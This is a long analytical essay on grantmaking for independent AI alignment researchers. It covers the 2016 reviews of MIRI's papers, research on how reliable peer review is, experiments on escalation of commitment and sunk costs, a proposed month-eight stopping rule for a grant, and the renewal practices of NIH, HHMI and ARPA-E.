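Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) lets readers compare the reviewers paper by paper. On the paper about self-reasoning systems, they largely agreed about quality. The external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety because future AI systems probably wouldn't reason by proving theorems. The other adviser rated it about as promising as other proposed safety research.

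Two external reviewers read a paper on predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. Both thought it added little, but they disagreed about almost everything else. One estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the ideas and a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. One said that earlier work already covered unbounded delays, while the other knew of no other paper that did.

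The reviewer with the longer estimate also found specific gaps in the proof of an important step. The other reviewer complained of hand-waving but did not identify those gaps. A funder who had hired only that reviewer would have received much the same overall verdict but missed the most useful criticism.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that a colleague had since posted clarifications. He called the harsher review quite good and agreed with nearly all of it. But he rejected the first reviewer's suggestion that a standard prediction method might have worked, because the paper included an example designed to make that method fail.

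Soares also explained that neither of two papers on logical uncertainty was very interesting on its own. One described how to respect logical relations between claims, and the other how to learn from statistical patterns in them. The simple methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to a more general result called logical induction. The external reviewers had assessed each paper separately, so they were badly placed to notice the conflict. An independent researcher's most valuable finding may similarly be a conflict between two unremarkable results, and reviewers will see it only if someone points it out.

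### Predicting the reviews

Before the reviews began, the funder asked Soares to forecast them. He gave the delay paper an 8% chance of a good reception from external reviewers and the self-reasoning paper a 10% chance. The second forecast looks too pessimistic, since that paper received the warmest external review of the three made public. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer said that the delay paper's proof did not establish its result. He did correctly predict that reviewers would criticize the paper for ignoring obvious simplifications.

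Any researcher could write such forecasts in an hour, and they make a bad review harder to explain away. If Jonas predicted that a reviewer would find his disputed step plausible, and the reviewer called it false, he would have to take the surprise seriously.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. In comments that Soares attached to his reply, his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the most useful safety ideas would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

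If Yudkowsky is right, an unimpressed review is weak evidence of failure, while an enthusiastic one is strong evidence of success. Suppose 20% of reviewers are enthusiastic about work that has made real progress and 5% about work that hasn't, and the funder initially puts the chance of real progress at 30%. One unimpressed review lowers that chance only to 27%, but one enthusiastic review raises it to 63%.

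However, the funder has to count all the reviews. If twelve people review the work independently and exactly one is enthusiastic, the chance of real progress falls to 0.21, because more of them would usually be enthusiastic if the progress were real. A researcher can make weak work look strong by showing a funder only the best of the twelve opinions.

### One good review and a larger grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It increased the grant sooner than it had expected to, mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Until then, the funder had found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

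On balance, the advisers' views still left the funder sceptical. But its staff now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. They also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because they had since made several others in AI safety.

This was a reasonable use of one review. The enthusiast had assessed a result that none of the external reviewers had seen in 2016, so their earlier verdicts did not count directly against it. Open Philanthropy was also practising hits-based giving. The review is somewhat weaker evidence because Open Philanthropy was searching for an enthusiast, and a funder who keeps looking will eventually find one.

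MIRI had meanwhile begun a new, mostly private line of research, looking for a way to build AI that people could align, without using the usual methods of machine learning. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress", along with disappointment about concrete results. A year later, Soares announced in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He didn't know whether the cause was the theory, the difficulty of the subject or their own execution. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

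This failure does not show that the 2016 reviewers were right, because they had read different work. MIRI continued its public research on agent foundations, including Vanessa Kosoy's. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described the approach the reviewers had examined as one of the most controversial in AI safety.

The 2020 announcement shows how little outsiders can learn about private research. They could not have noticed that the new project was failing, because they had nothing to read. Between 2019 and 2020 the public account went from steady progress to failure, although MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the change more gently as less concrete progress than expected. The people who had started the project ended it, partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before such slow work produced results.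 A reviewer of technical quality would never have raised that reason for stopping.

### Reviewing one person

Few funders could afford such a process for an independent researcher. At $60 an hour, Dewey's 100 hours alone would cost $6,000, a tenth of a $60,000 stipend. The review also took a lot of MIRI's time. A lone researcher who spent three weeks preparing papers and answering questions would lose about 6% of the year.

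Open Philanthropy had reasons besides the papers to support MIRI, such as MIRI's influence on other researchers. A newcomer in the first year of a grant usually has no such record. An institute can also survive a harsh review and publish an 18-page reply, but the same review may end an individual researcher's career. Keeping the reviewers anonymous does little to protect the person under review.

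The comparison with an unsupervised student fits individual researchers better than it fits MIRI, where researchers at least had one another. If the advisers were right about the value of supervision, a disappointing year may be due as much to a researcher's working conditions as to the project. A funder could then get more from paying for a mentor than from replacing the grantee.

Other parts of the process would be easy to copy. The funder asked about technical quality and relevance to AI risk separately, which kept reviewers' dislike of the agenda from lowering their opinion of the mathematics. The funder also let MIRI choose most of the evidence, predict the reviewers' verdicts and respond to them publicly.

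Two reviewers could each spend five hours reading an individual researcher's notes and talking to the researcher. At $100 an hour, this would cost $1,000, less than 2% of the stipend. The funder should choose one reviewer who finds the approach promising and one who doubts it, to see which criticisms don't depend on taste.

Outside reviewers would need to see failed attempts as well as finished work, since only the failures distinguish Ruth's project from Jonas's at month six. If Farid's reviewer asked what he had learned about corrigibility since month three, the search tool would not help him answer. Whether corrigibility is worth defining at all is a much harder question, and reviewers won't settle it in five hours.

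### Do reviewers agree, and do their scores predict anything?

Reviewers disagree about mainstream science too, so their disagreement over MIRI may not have come from the strangeness of the subject. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experts to assess 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's usual procedure. The experts showed essentially no agreement. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

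The applications were all fairly strong, since NIH had funded every one of them, in some cases after a revision. Reviewers might have agreed much more about hopeless applications. But renewal decisions are often difficult because there, too, the funder has already rejected the weakest applicants.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) is more encouraging. It compared the application scores of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the research later produced. Among applicants with similar records and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. So the scores contained some information that a funder could not have got from a CV.

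The two findings are compatible. One reviewer's opinion can be mostly noise while the average of several still contains a weak signal, which shows up clearly across 130,000 grants. Suppose that only 20% of the variation in individual scores reflects the application and the rest reflects who read it. If three reviewers score independently, about 43% of the variation in their average reflects the application. With twelve reviewers, it is 75%. When one manager evaluates each application, as was usual at the Long-Term Future Fund by 2023, it is only 20% under the same assumption.

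Neither study tested renewals of unusual projects. Reviewers of a renewal can examine a year of work as well as a plan, which should help. Li and Agha's measures of success also suit alignment poorly, because publications and citations miss illegible output almost entirely. They partly measure whether other scientists liked the work, so a reviewer could predict them well by knowing what is fashionable.

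### Reviewers and the taste of the field

Many alignment researchers distrust outside review because reviewers may reward what the field already recognises. If they do, researchers will learn to produce recognisable work, and those who succeed will become the next reviewers. One forum commenter described how this could entrench a particular idea of good research. Independent researchers with unusual theories suffer most, and funding such theories is one of the main reasons to support people outside institutions.

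The MIRI reviews contain some evidence for this view. One professor wrote that the institute's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and admitted reading their other papers without much care. Soares thought the difference in taste was deliberate and useful. MIRI looked for problems that established methods did not suit, hoping that some would be easy once somebody tried. The reviewer who suggested a standard prediction method may also have wrongly treated the paper as part of a familiar subject.

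Dewey considered the objection carefully in 2017 and mostly sided with the reviewers. He thought their summaries of the papers were generally accurate and thoughtful, which one would not expect if they had dismissed the work for being unfamiliar. Academics had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as corrigibility, so they weren't rejecting ideas just because they were associated with MIRI. He estimated that agent foundations research had around a 10% chance of being very helpful.

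But he gave a counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. Very few other philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on communication and social dynamics. He didn't draw the same conclusion about the computer science because he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied it closely and found it convincing.

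This suggests that asking how people's opinions change after they spend serious time on the work is a better test than counting supporters. If most people who study a theory closely come to view it more favourably, the general lack of interest may be a matter of taste. But people who are already sympathetic are more likely to study it closely, so the funder should choose some of the readers and pay them. Christiano's relative optimism about MIRI is hard to interpret for this reason. He may have understood the problems better than the other advisers, or he may have started out with more of MIRI's assumptions.

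The objection can also protect bad work. If praise is taken as proof that a theory is good and indifference as proof that it is ahead of its time, no review can count against it. A researcher who expects reviewers to miss the point should say in advance what a competent critic could find that would change the plan, such as an error in a proof or an earlier paper with the same result. These criticisms depend much less on taste, and the reviewer who doubted MIRI's delay paper still gave MIRI's staff a list of gaps to repair.

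The commenter who worried about entrenched taste proposed competitions in which judges compare two anonymous proposals point by point. Removing the names would stop judges from favouring well-known people, but they could still favour familiar approaches. In a small field, judges would often recognise the author anyway.

### When activity becomes cheap

Quick searches and expert reviews both rely partly on visible work, such as code, posts and drafts. That work used to take effort, so a lot of it was some evidence that a project was making progress. AI tools have weakened this evidence. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

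At the top of that range, programmers do 2.8 times as much visible coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. Someone who judged progress by the amount of coding would overestimate it badly. These figures are about software, where a release is much easier to recognise than a result in alignment theory.

AI tools could make tidy code and a readable report much weaker evidence that a project is viable. Suppose, as an invented example, that without AI, 60% of viable projects and 20% of the others have both after a year. Finding them would raise the chance that the silent slow project is viable from 0.23 to 0.47. If AI tools raised those percentages to 95% and 80%, the same finding would raise the chance only to 0.26. With these tools, Farid could build his search tool in a few days and spend the rest of the year adding features to it.

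On the same assumptions, a complete absence of code and reports would lower the chance to 0.13 without AI and to 0.07 with it, so the absence is more worrying when AI is available. A funder shouldn't apply this to a theorist who works on paper and doesn't use the tools. Penalizing silence more harshly would mostly lead to more AI-generated reports.

AI systems could also do some of the reviewing. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers. For papers in the Nature family of journals, about 31% of GPT-4's points overlapped with a human reviewer's, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. Today's much newer models would probably write better reviews. But human reviewers agree with each other so little that matching their overlap is a low standard.

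A funder could use its past reviews for a more useful test, checking whether an AI system finds the same errors that human experts found. Unpublished reviews of old grants would work better than the 2016 reviews of MIRI, which have been public for years, so a model may have learned the answers in training.

Searching is probably the easiest part of a review to automate. In 2021, Sempere imagined that someone could automate evaluations like his, perhaps using the reports that grantees send to their funder. An AI system could now repeat his searches for all of the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants at little cost. It would not find results kept in a private folder, so somebody would still have to ask the researcher about those.

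## Experiments on why people keep backing failing projects

An outside review changes nothing if the reader is determined to carry on. For half a century, psychologists have studied escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. In most of their experiments, students spend imaginary money.

A funder or researcher might keep a failing project going because they want to justify an earlier decision, don't want to waste the money and time already put into it, see room for hope in ambiguous results, or don't want to hurt someone. Each cause needs a different remedy. Experimenters have tested self-justification and sunk costs directly, but they have only partly tested the role of hope and have hardly tested unwillingness to hurt someone.

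### Defending one's own choice

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play managers dividing a company's research and development money. Some students first chose which of two divisions to back, while others were told that someone else had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a further sum. Students gave the chosen division the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

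Students who had made the first decision gave the struggling division more money than students who inherited that decision, though both groups read the same bad results. Any need the division had for more money can't alone explain this difference. The usual explanation is self-justification, in which spending more lets people keep believing that their first decision was sound.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986) recreated the condition in which Staw's students had escalated, but their participants either cut the failing division's funds or split the money about evenly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online replication database, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered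 experiment. Responsibility probably makes some people persist, but a funder shouldn't assume that everyone who approved a failing grant will defend it.

Handing the decision to a committee may not help. In *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) ran a similar exercise with 183 people and found the effect of responsibility in both groups and individuals.

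### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back, so it shouldn't affect later decisions. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether it does by randomly charging the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at a university theatre $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six people who had bought as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

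This experiment used real money, but its statistical evidence is weak. The differences are significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in just the predicted direction.

The effect of money already spent was much larger in hypothetical decisions. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that their company had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect, when a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the remaining $1 million. Other students were asked whether to spend $1 million to start building such a plane when the competitor's was already on sale, and only 10 of 60 said yes.

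Part of this gap may be sensible. For another $1 million, the first group would own a $10 million plane, while the second might expect a cheap and inferior one. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and raised the cost of the new plane to $10 million. Again only 10 of 60 agreed, but these students had to commit ten times as much new money as the first group. A researcher with one step of a proof left is also right to value that step more than somebody starting from nothing would, provided the step is likely to be true.

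Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions may not measure sunk costs. Students imagined having paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, $100 for Michigan and $50 for Wisconsin, and expecting to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of these students, 54% chose Michigan, but when other students imagined winning a free trip to either place, 51% still chose Michigan. Students may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. Arkes and Blumer used the same question to show that economics students who had just studied sunk costs did no better than psychology students, so that result is poor evidence on whether training helps.

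*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* found a large sunk cost effect across 20 laboratory experiments, and a stronger one for information technology projects than for others. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined 35 years of research on many possible reasons people keep backing failing projects, including sunk costs, how close the project is to completion, how risky it is and what information people have about it. They also compared the theories behind these influences. Pooling results can't fully separate influences that the original experiments mixed together, as the plane question mixed money spent with nearness to completion.

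Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, offers one reason why money already lost affects decisions about whether to continue. Someone who has lost a lot feels each further loss less, but would greatly value getting back to even. Suppose that a funder has spent $60,000, that another $60,000 will buy either nothing or a result worth $120,000, and that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. Stopping means a certain loss of $60,000, with a pain of about 7.7 (the square root of 60). Renewing means either no loss or a loss of $120,000, with a pain of about 11. The funder will therefore renew whenever the chance of success is above 29%, while someone who ignored the first $60,000 would want a chance above 50%.

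### Hope and kindness

Arkes and Blumer also asked students to rate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those who had already spent most of the money gave 41 on average, and those who had spent nothing gave 34. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the extra optimism encouraged the spending or followed from the decision to spend. They didn't vary how clear the bad news was, so their experiment doesn't show that people are more hopeful when bad news is ambiguous.

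In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias toward good news in the information people sought after a bad result, contrary to a widely cited earlier study. If hope distorts funders' renewal decisions, it may do so mainly when they interpret mixed reports. This is plausible for alignment theory, where even experts can struggle to tell a partial result from a failed one.

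A grantmaker who refuses a renewal often takes away someone's income, which the students who abandoned an imaginary plane did not. JJ Hepburn's account of such refusals shows how personal they can feel. The closest experimental evidence is from Olivola (2018), who ran eight online experiments with 6,076 participants and reported that people also persist with something because of what somebody else has invested in it. A funder might likewise feel bound to renew a grant because the researcher has already spent a year on the question. Funders might also want to spare the researcher pain, a separate motive that is plausible but untested in grantmakers. None of these experiments involved grantmakers deciding about real grantees.

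### The funder who chose the grantee, the researcher who chose the question

Self-justification is easier for funders to remove than for grantees, because a manager who didn't approve the original grant has no earlier decision to defend. Staw's result supports giving the renewal decision to somebody new, but only modestly, because replications have been mixed. Staff turnover can help for the same reason, although the grantee loses an informed reader.

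The amount already spent can still influence a new manager. When Arkes and Blumer described the nearly finished plane as another company's, 64% of students still favored completing it, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company that was building it. Hiding past spending from the reviewer may therefore help, as may asking whether they would fund the remaining work if somebody proposed it today.

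Jonas can't hand his project to someone with no stake in it. He chose the question, has spent a year on it, and will have to explain that year to his next employer or funder. He also has the most reason for hope, because he knows every variant he hasn't tried. He may not want to disappoint a mentor who vouched for him. A funder could lose the same $60,000 and still have dozens of other grants to think about.

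Researchers may also turn down something better to avoid making their earlier work look wasted. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, a bankrupt competitor offers a better printing press for $10,000. Of the students who imagined having just bought delivery trucks, 77% said they would buy the press, compared with 53% of those who imagined having just bought a press. Farid might similarly keep improving his search tool after someone else releases a better one.

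Persistence is sometimes reasonable. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person waiting for a bus, who may be right to keep waiting because the bus becomes more likely to arrive as time passes. Similarly, a project may be more likely to succeed once several necessary steps are complete. But Jonas has failed at the same step five times, and those failures haven't brought him any closer to proving it.

### What helps people stop

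*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to get people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. The most effective were making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

With a minimum target, the funder and researcher ask "did this happen by the date we agreed?" instead of "should we give up?" They decide what counts as failure before either has anything to defend. They can still argue afterwards, but they would have to argue against their own earlier judgement.

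The evidence for judging people on their decisions has weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, which tested accountability for process and for outcomes in two experiments. Neither experiment reproduced the original effects, even though the second used a stronger intervention and a larger sample. The replication didn't test minimum targets, so the case for those still rests largely on the 1992 study.

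Under hits-based giving, a manager's last few results are a poor guide to their judgement, so funders have another reason to look at how managers decide as well as at results. A fund could ask each manager to record why they renewed a grant, what evidence they had and what would have changed their mind.

### A stopping rule for a year of theory

Suppose Jonas receives $60,000 for his twelve months of work on the proof. Before he starts, he and the funder agree that by the end of month eight he must have proved the intermediate step, found a counterexample to it, or shown why a whole class of attempts can't succeed. Each result counts equally, so he has a reason to ask whether the step is false.

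| When | Jonas | The funder |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Writes down the question, the uncertain step and the target | Chooses two readers who had no part in approving the grant |
| Months 1–8 | Tries any route and keeps a dated list of attempts and why they failed | Pays the stipend and offers a call in month four, for advice only |
| End of month 8 | Sends the list and any results | Asks the readers whether he met the target |
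| If he met it | Continues with the proof | Guarantees six more months after the first year |
| If he missed it | Stops the proof, writes up the attempts, then looks for a new question or a job | Pays the stipend to month 12 but does not renew this question |

The last four months of the grant act as a tie-off grant that Jonas already has. He earns nothing extra by pretending until December that the proof is going well, and the funder doesn't have to choose between renewing a hopeless project and leaving him with nothing. Ending the grant with two months' pay instead would save the funder $10,000. A poorer fund might prefer that, but it would give Jonas more reason to hide bad news in month seven.

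The rule will sometimes stop good work. If 100 slow projects like those in the earlier probability example are all still silent after eight months, about 25 of them are viable. If 70% of the viable projects and 30% of the others meet their targets, as before, the rule stops about 60 projects, including about 8 viable ones. Of the 40 that continue, about 44% are viable. The funder would also have to set aside an average of $12,000 for each of the 100 grants to cover the promised extensions.

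Nobody has tested this rule. The month-eight date is a compromise between giving Jonas time to fail and leaving him time to write up the failures.

### When the threat of stopping backfires

A stopping rule may lead researchers to choose safe work that is unlikely to be stopped. Manso's formal model had predicted this danger, and Ederer and Manso (2013) tested for it in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, using experiments with 379 people recruited through a Harvard Business School laboratory.

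Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, the sugar and lemon content, a colour and a price, with more than six million possible combinations. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for selling in the business district. The most profitable strategy was to sell by the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so participants who moved there usually did worse at first. After each period participants saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback.

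Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to pay schemes. The amounts are in francs, worth one cent each.

| Pay scheme | Early choices outside the business district | Participants who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods only | 82% | Over 80% |
| The same, but the experiment ends after 10 periods if profits are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
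| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone it stops | 59% | 65% |

"Early" means the first 10 periods, and the last column leaves out people whose experiment was cut short. Participants who could fail early without losing pay, and who gained from later success, explored the most and made the highest profit. They averaged 111 francs per period over the whole experiment, compared with 102 on a fixed wage and 96 when pay depended on all profits. Adding the threat of termination removed most of this advantage.

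The benefit of compensation is less certain. It raised early exploration, but the effect was barely statistically significant. The final column leaves out participants who were stopped, 18% of those without compensation and 27% of those with it, so it compares groups that were selected differently. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at locations after 10 periods, compensation no longer made a significant difference. The harm from the threat without compensation remained.

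Most alignment stipends resemble the fixed wage in Ederer and Manso's experiment. Participants on the fixed wage explored a fair amount, but only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for later profits. Without records, a researcher can easily repeat a failed attempt. Ederer and Manso didn't test a fixed wage combined with the threat of termination, an arrangement that would be closer to a one-year stipend with an uncertain renewal.

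It isn't yet clear whether the results will replicate elsewhere. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### Early freedom and a late deadline

The threshold in the lemonade experiment explains much of the damage done by the threat. Participants could earn 800 francs without leaving the business district, so the safest response was to stay there. Ederer and Manso acknowledge that their prediction depended on this choice of threshold. A funder who demands "a public output by month eight" sets the same kind of threshold, and Farid can meet it with his search tool.

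Jonas's target is harder to meet with safe work because it requires learning something new about the uncertain step. For Farid, an equivalent target might be a definition of corrigibility that handles five agreed test cases, or a proof that two of its requirements conflict. Such targets should reduce the temptation to do safe work, although Ederer and Manso didn't test a threshold that only exploration could meet.

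Jonas faces no penalty for failed attempts before month eight, and he adds them to his list as evidence that he has been exploring. The funder can ask about them on the month-four call but can't shorten the grant because of them. But an earlier deadline would be riskier. If Ruth had needed a finished result by month six, her funder would have stopped her three months before the test that settled her question.

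The six-month extension supplies the later reward that a plain stipend lacks. As in Manso's model, it has to be a firm promise.

The rule binds at month eight only if the readers decide whether Jonas met the target, not whether they feel hopeful about the proof. He should be able to change the question, but only before month six, with dated reasons and a new target that the readers accept. Otherwise he could change the target just as he was about to miss it. The funder can always break its own rule, but it should record why, and later check whether the projects it made exceptions for did better than the ones it stopped.

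### From an hour in a laboratory to a year's grant

The lemonade sessions lasted about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. They had 20 attempts and learned their profit after each one. An alignment theorist may get only a few serious attempts in a year, and nobody can give them a profit figure afterwards. The experimenters also made exploration worthwhile by placing the best strategy at the school. Their results can show how people respond to a pay scheme when exploring is a good idea, but not how much an alignment researcher should explore.

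The threat of termination could do more harm in real grants than in the lemonade experiment, where it cost participants a few dollars, because losing a stipend can mean losing a home or a career. Under that threat, more risk-averse participants explored less and were less likely to find the best location, and a researcher without savings has good reason to be risk-averse. But many independent researchers care more about their question than participants cared about a simulated lemonade stand, so they may keep exploring without a bonus.

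The experiments on escalation are further from grantmaking in some ways. Staw's students made at most two decisions about imaginary money, and most of Arkes and Blumer's made only one. They had no past relationship with a grantee, and no grantee was waiting for an answer. Real funders also learn from their earlier decisions. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting too long with an earlier project affected later escalation differently from abandoning one too early. A funder who regrets renewing Jonas may therefore treat the next quiet project differently from one who regrets stopping Ruth, even if the evidence is the same. This is another reason to agree on the target before the grant begins.

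## What science agencies and investors show about stopping projects

Science agencies, banks and venture capitalists regularly decide whether to keep funding work that may be failing, with real money and over several years. Unlike experiments, their records don't show what a stopped project would have produced. Most studies of these decisions also measure success by papers, citations, patents or profits, and an alignment theorist may have none of these.

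### Long terms for proven scientists

The best-known evidence for patient funding comes from American biomedical research. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appointed scientists for five years, a term it has since lengthened to seven. It let them choose their own questions and was lenient at the first review. Scientists who weren't reappointed got about two more years of declining support. NIH mostly paid for specified projects over shorter terms. Its reviewers judged a first renewal as strictly as any other, and funding ended if they turned it down.

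In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that a Hughes appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. Hughes investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work.

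The rise in failures suggests that they took bigger risks and weren't simply better scientists, but people who publish 39% more papers should have more failures anyway, which weakens this evidence. The rise in top papers is more striking because it is well over twice the rise in output.

The main weakness is selection. The institute's committees look for people who are about to do great work, and they may have noticed signs of it that prizes and publication lists don't show. An appointment also brings money and prestige, so the lenient review can't explain all of the appointees' success.

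Hughes investigators had university posts, laboratories and a record that had already impressed a demanding committee. An independent researcher with strong references and years of public work, such as Vanessa Kosoy, is somewhat comparable, but a newcomer like Jonas isn't, so the study gives his funder little reason to wait another year for his proof. Funders could more easily copy the two years of declining support, since they serve the same purpose as a tie-off grant. The same proportion of a twelve-month stipend would be almost five months of reduced pay.

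Support for a person can also produce results that a reviewer wouldn't think to check for. Azoulay and Li, in *Scientific Grant Funding*, recall that the US National Science Foundation gave a young professor, Ronald Rivest, a grant titled "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used the money to develop the RSA cryptosystem, which laid the foundation for secure commerce on the internet. One famous success doesn't show how often this happens, but a funder who wants to catch drift should remember that the grant's broad title left Rivest room to change direction.

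### Who loses a renewal

Hughes investigators might take more risks because their funder is unusually tolerant, even if NIH reviewers treat risky work fairly. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) therefore studied NIH renewals directly, using 103,164 cycles of the agency's standard research grant and its equivalents between 1980 and 2015. Scientists could compete for renewal at the end of each cycle.

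Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk-taking in four ways. For each measure, they compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for differences between investigators, institutions and grants.

| Sign of risk-taking | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, very good or very bad | 9.5 percentage points lower |
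| Work that disrupts earlier research instead of consolidating it | 11.1 points lower |
| A move away from the investigator's own earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| A topic far from what others in the field are studying | 4.0 points lower |

For results at the extremes, this means roughly 37 renewals in every 100 grants instead of 46.

Reviewers may be right to refuse some of these renewals. All four measures depend on how the grant turned out, and a reviewer who rejects a scientist after a very bad result may simply be doing their job by penalizing failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this possibility seriously, but they also find that when risky grants did win renewal, patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants. We would expect this if reviewers held risky work to a higher standard and renewed only the best of it, but it doesn't show what the rejected grants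 would have produced.

The penalty was larger for inexperienced investigators and in more novel areas of research. Many independent alignment researchers are inexperienced and work in novel areas. More novel research was renewed at higher rates, though, so reviewers weren't simply hostile to new subjects.

The lower rate for scientists who moved away from their earlier work is relevant to drift. Some had probably found a better question and others had probably wandered, but the statistics don't distinguish the two groups. An alignment funder can better tell them apart by asking for dated reasons for each change of direction. The funder can't easily calculate the other measures, because forum posts and private proofs have no reliable citation counts. But it could check its own files to see whether it refuses renewals more often to people whose first grant was a long shot.

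### Quarterly ratings at an energy agency

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, funds risky energy technology. Its programme directors are scientists and engineers who usually serve for about three years. They meet each team at least once a quarter and rate its project green if it is meeting its milestones, yellow if it has missed some but can recover, and red if it has missed critical ones and may not recover.

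Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed the agency's internal records, and the National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations* reports many of their results. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to understand why and what the team has learned. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or remove it. If the team met its targets easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. On average, the agency extended projects by half a year and added $0.2 million to their budgets.

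The agency ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%, and nearly all of those were red at the end. But about 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so the agency let most troubled projects continue. Of projects that were red in one quarter, 29% were yellow and 5% green in the next. On these figures, a rule ending projects after two red quarters in a row, which the agency does not have, would have stopped roughly two-thirds of the projects that turned red. About a third of the projects it stopped would otherwise have left red by the following quarter.

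This seems to favour judgement over fixed rules, but the ratings depend on milestones that the directors can change. Some projects may have moved from red to yellow because the team solved its problem, and others because the director removed a milestone the team had missed. An alignment funder who copied these ratings should keep the original targets on file, or every project could gradually reach green through changes to its milestones.

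*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that program directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early research results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The directors may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but losing money midway may also have disrupted teams and led them to publish less. Because projects weren't cut at random, the study can't separate these explanations.

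ARPA-E can risk supporting doubtful projects partly because it can change them later. Almost half of its projects would not have been funded if it had strictly followed reviewers' scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, report that directors favour proposals on which reviewers disagree, with no significant loss of short-term performance. An alignment funder that practises hits-based giving could likewise fund more long shots if it were better at noticing which ones had stalled.

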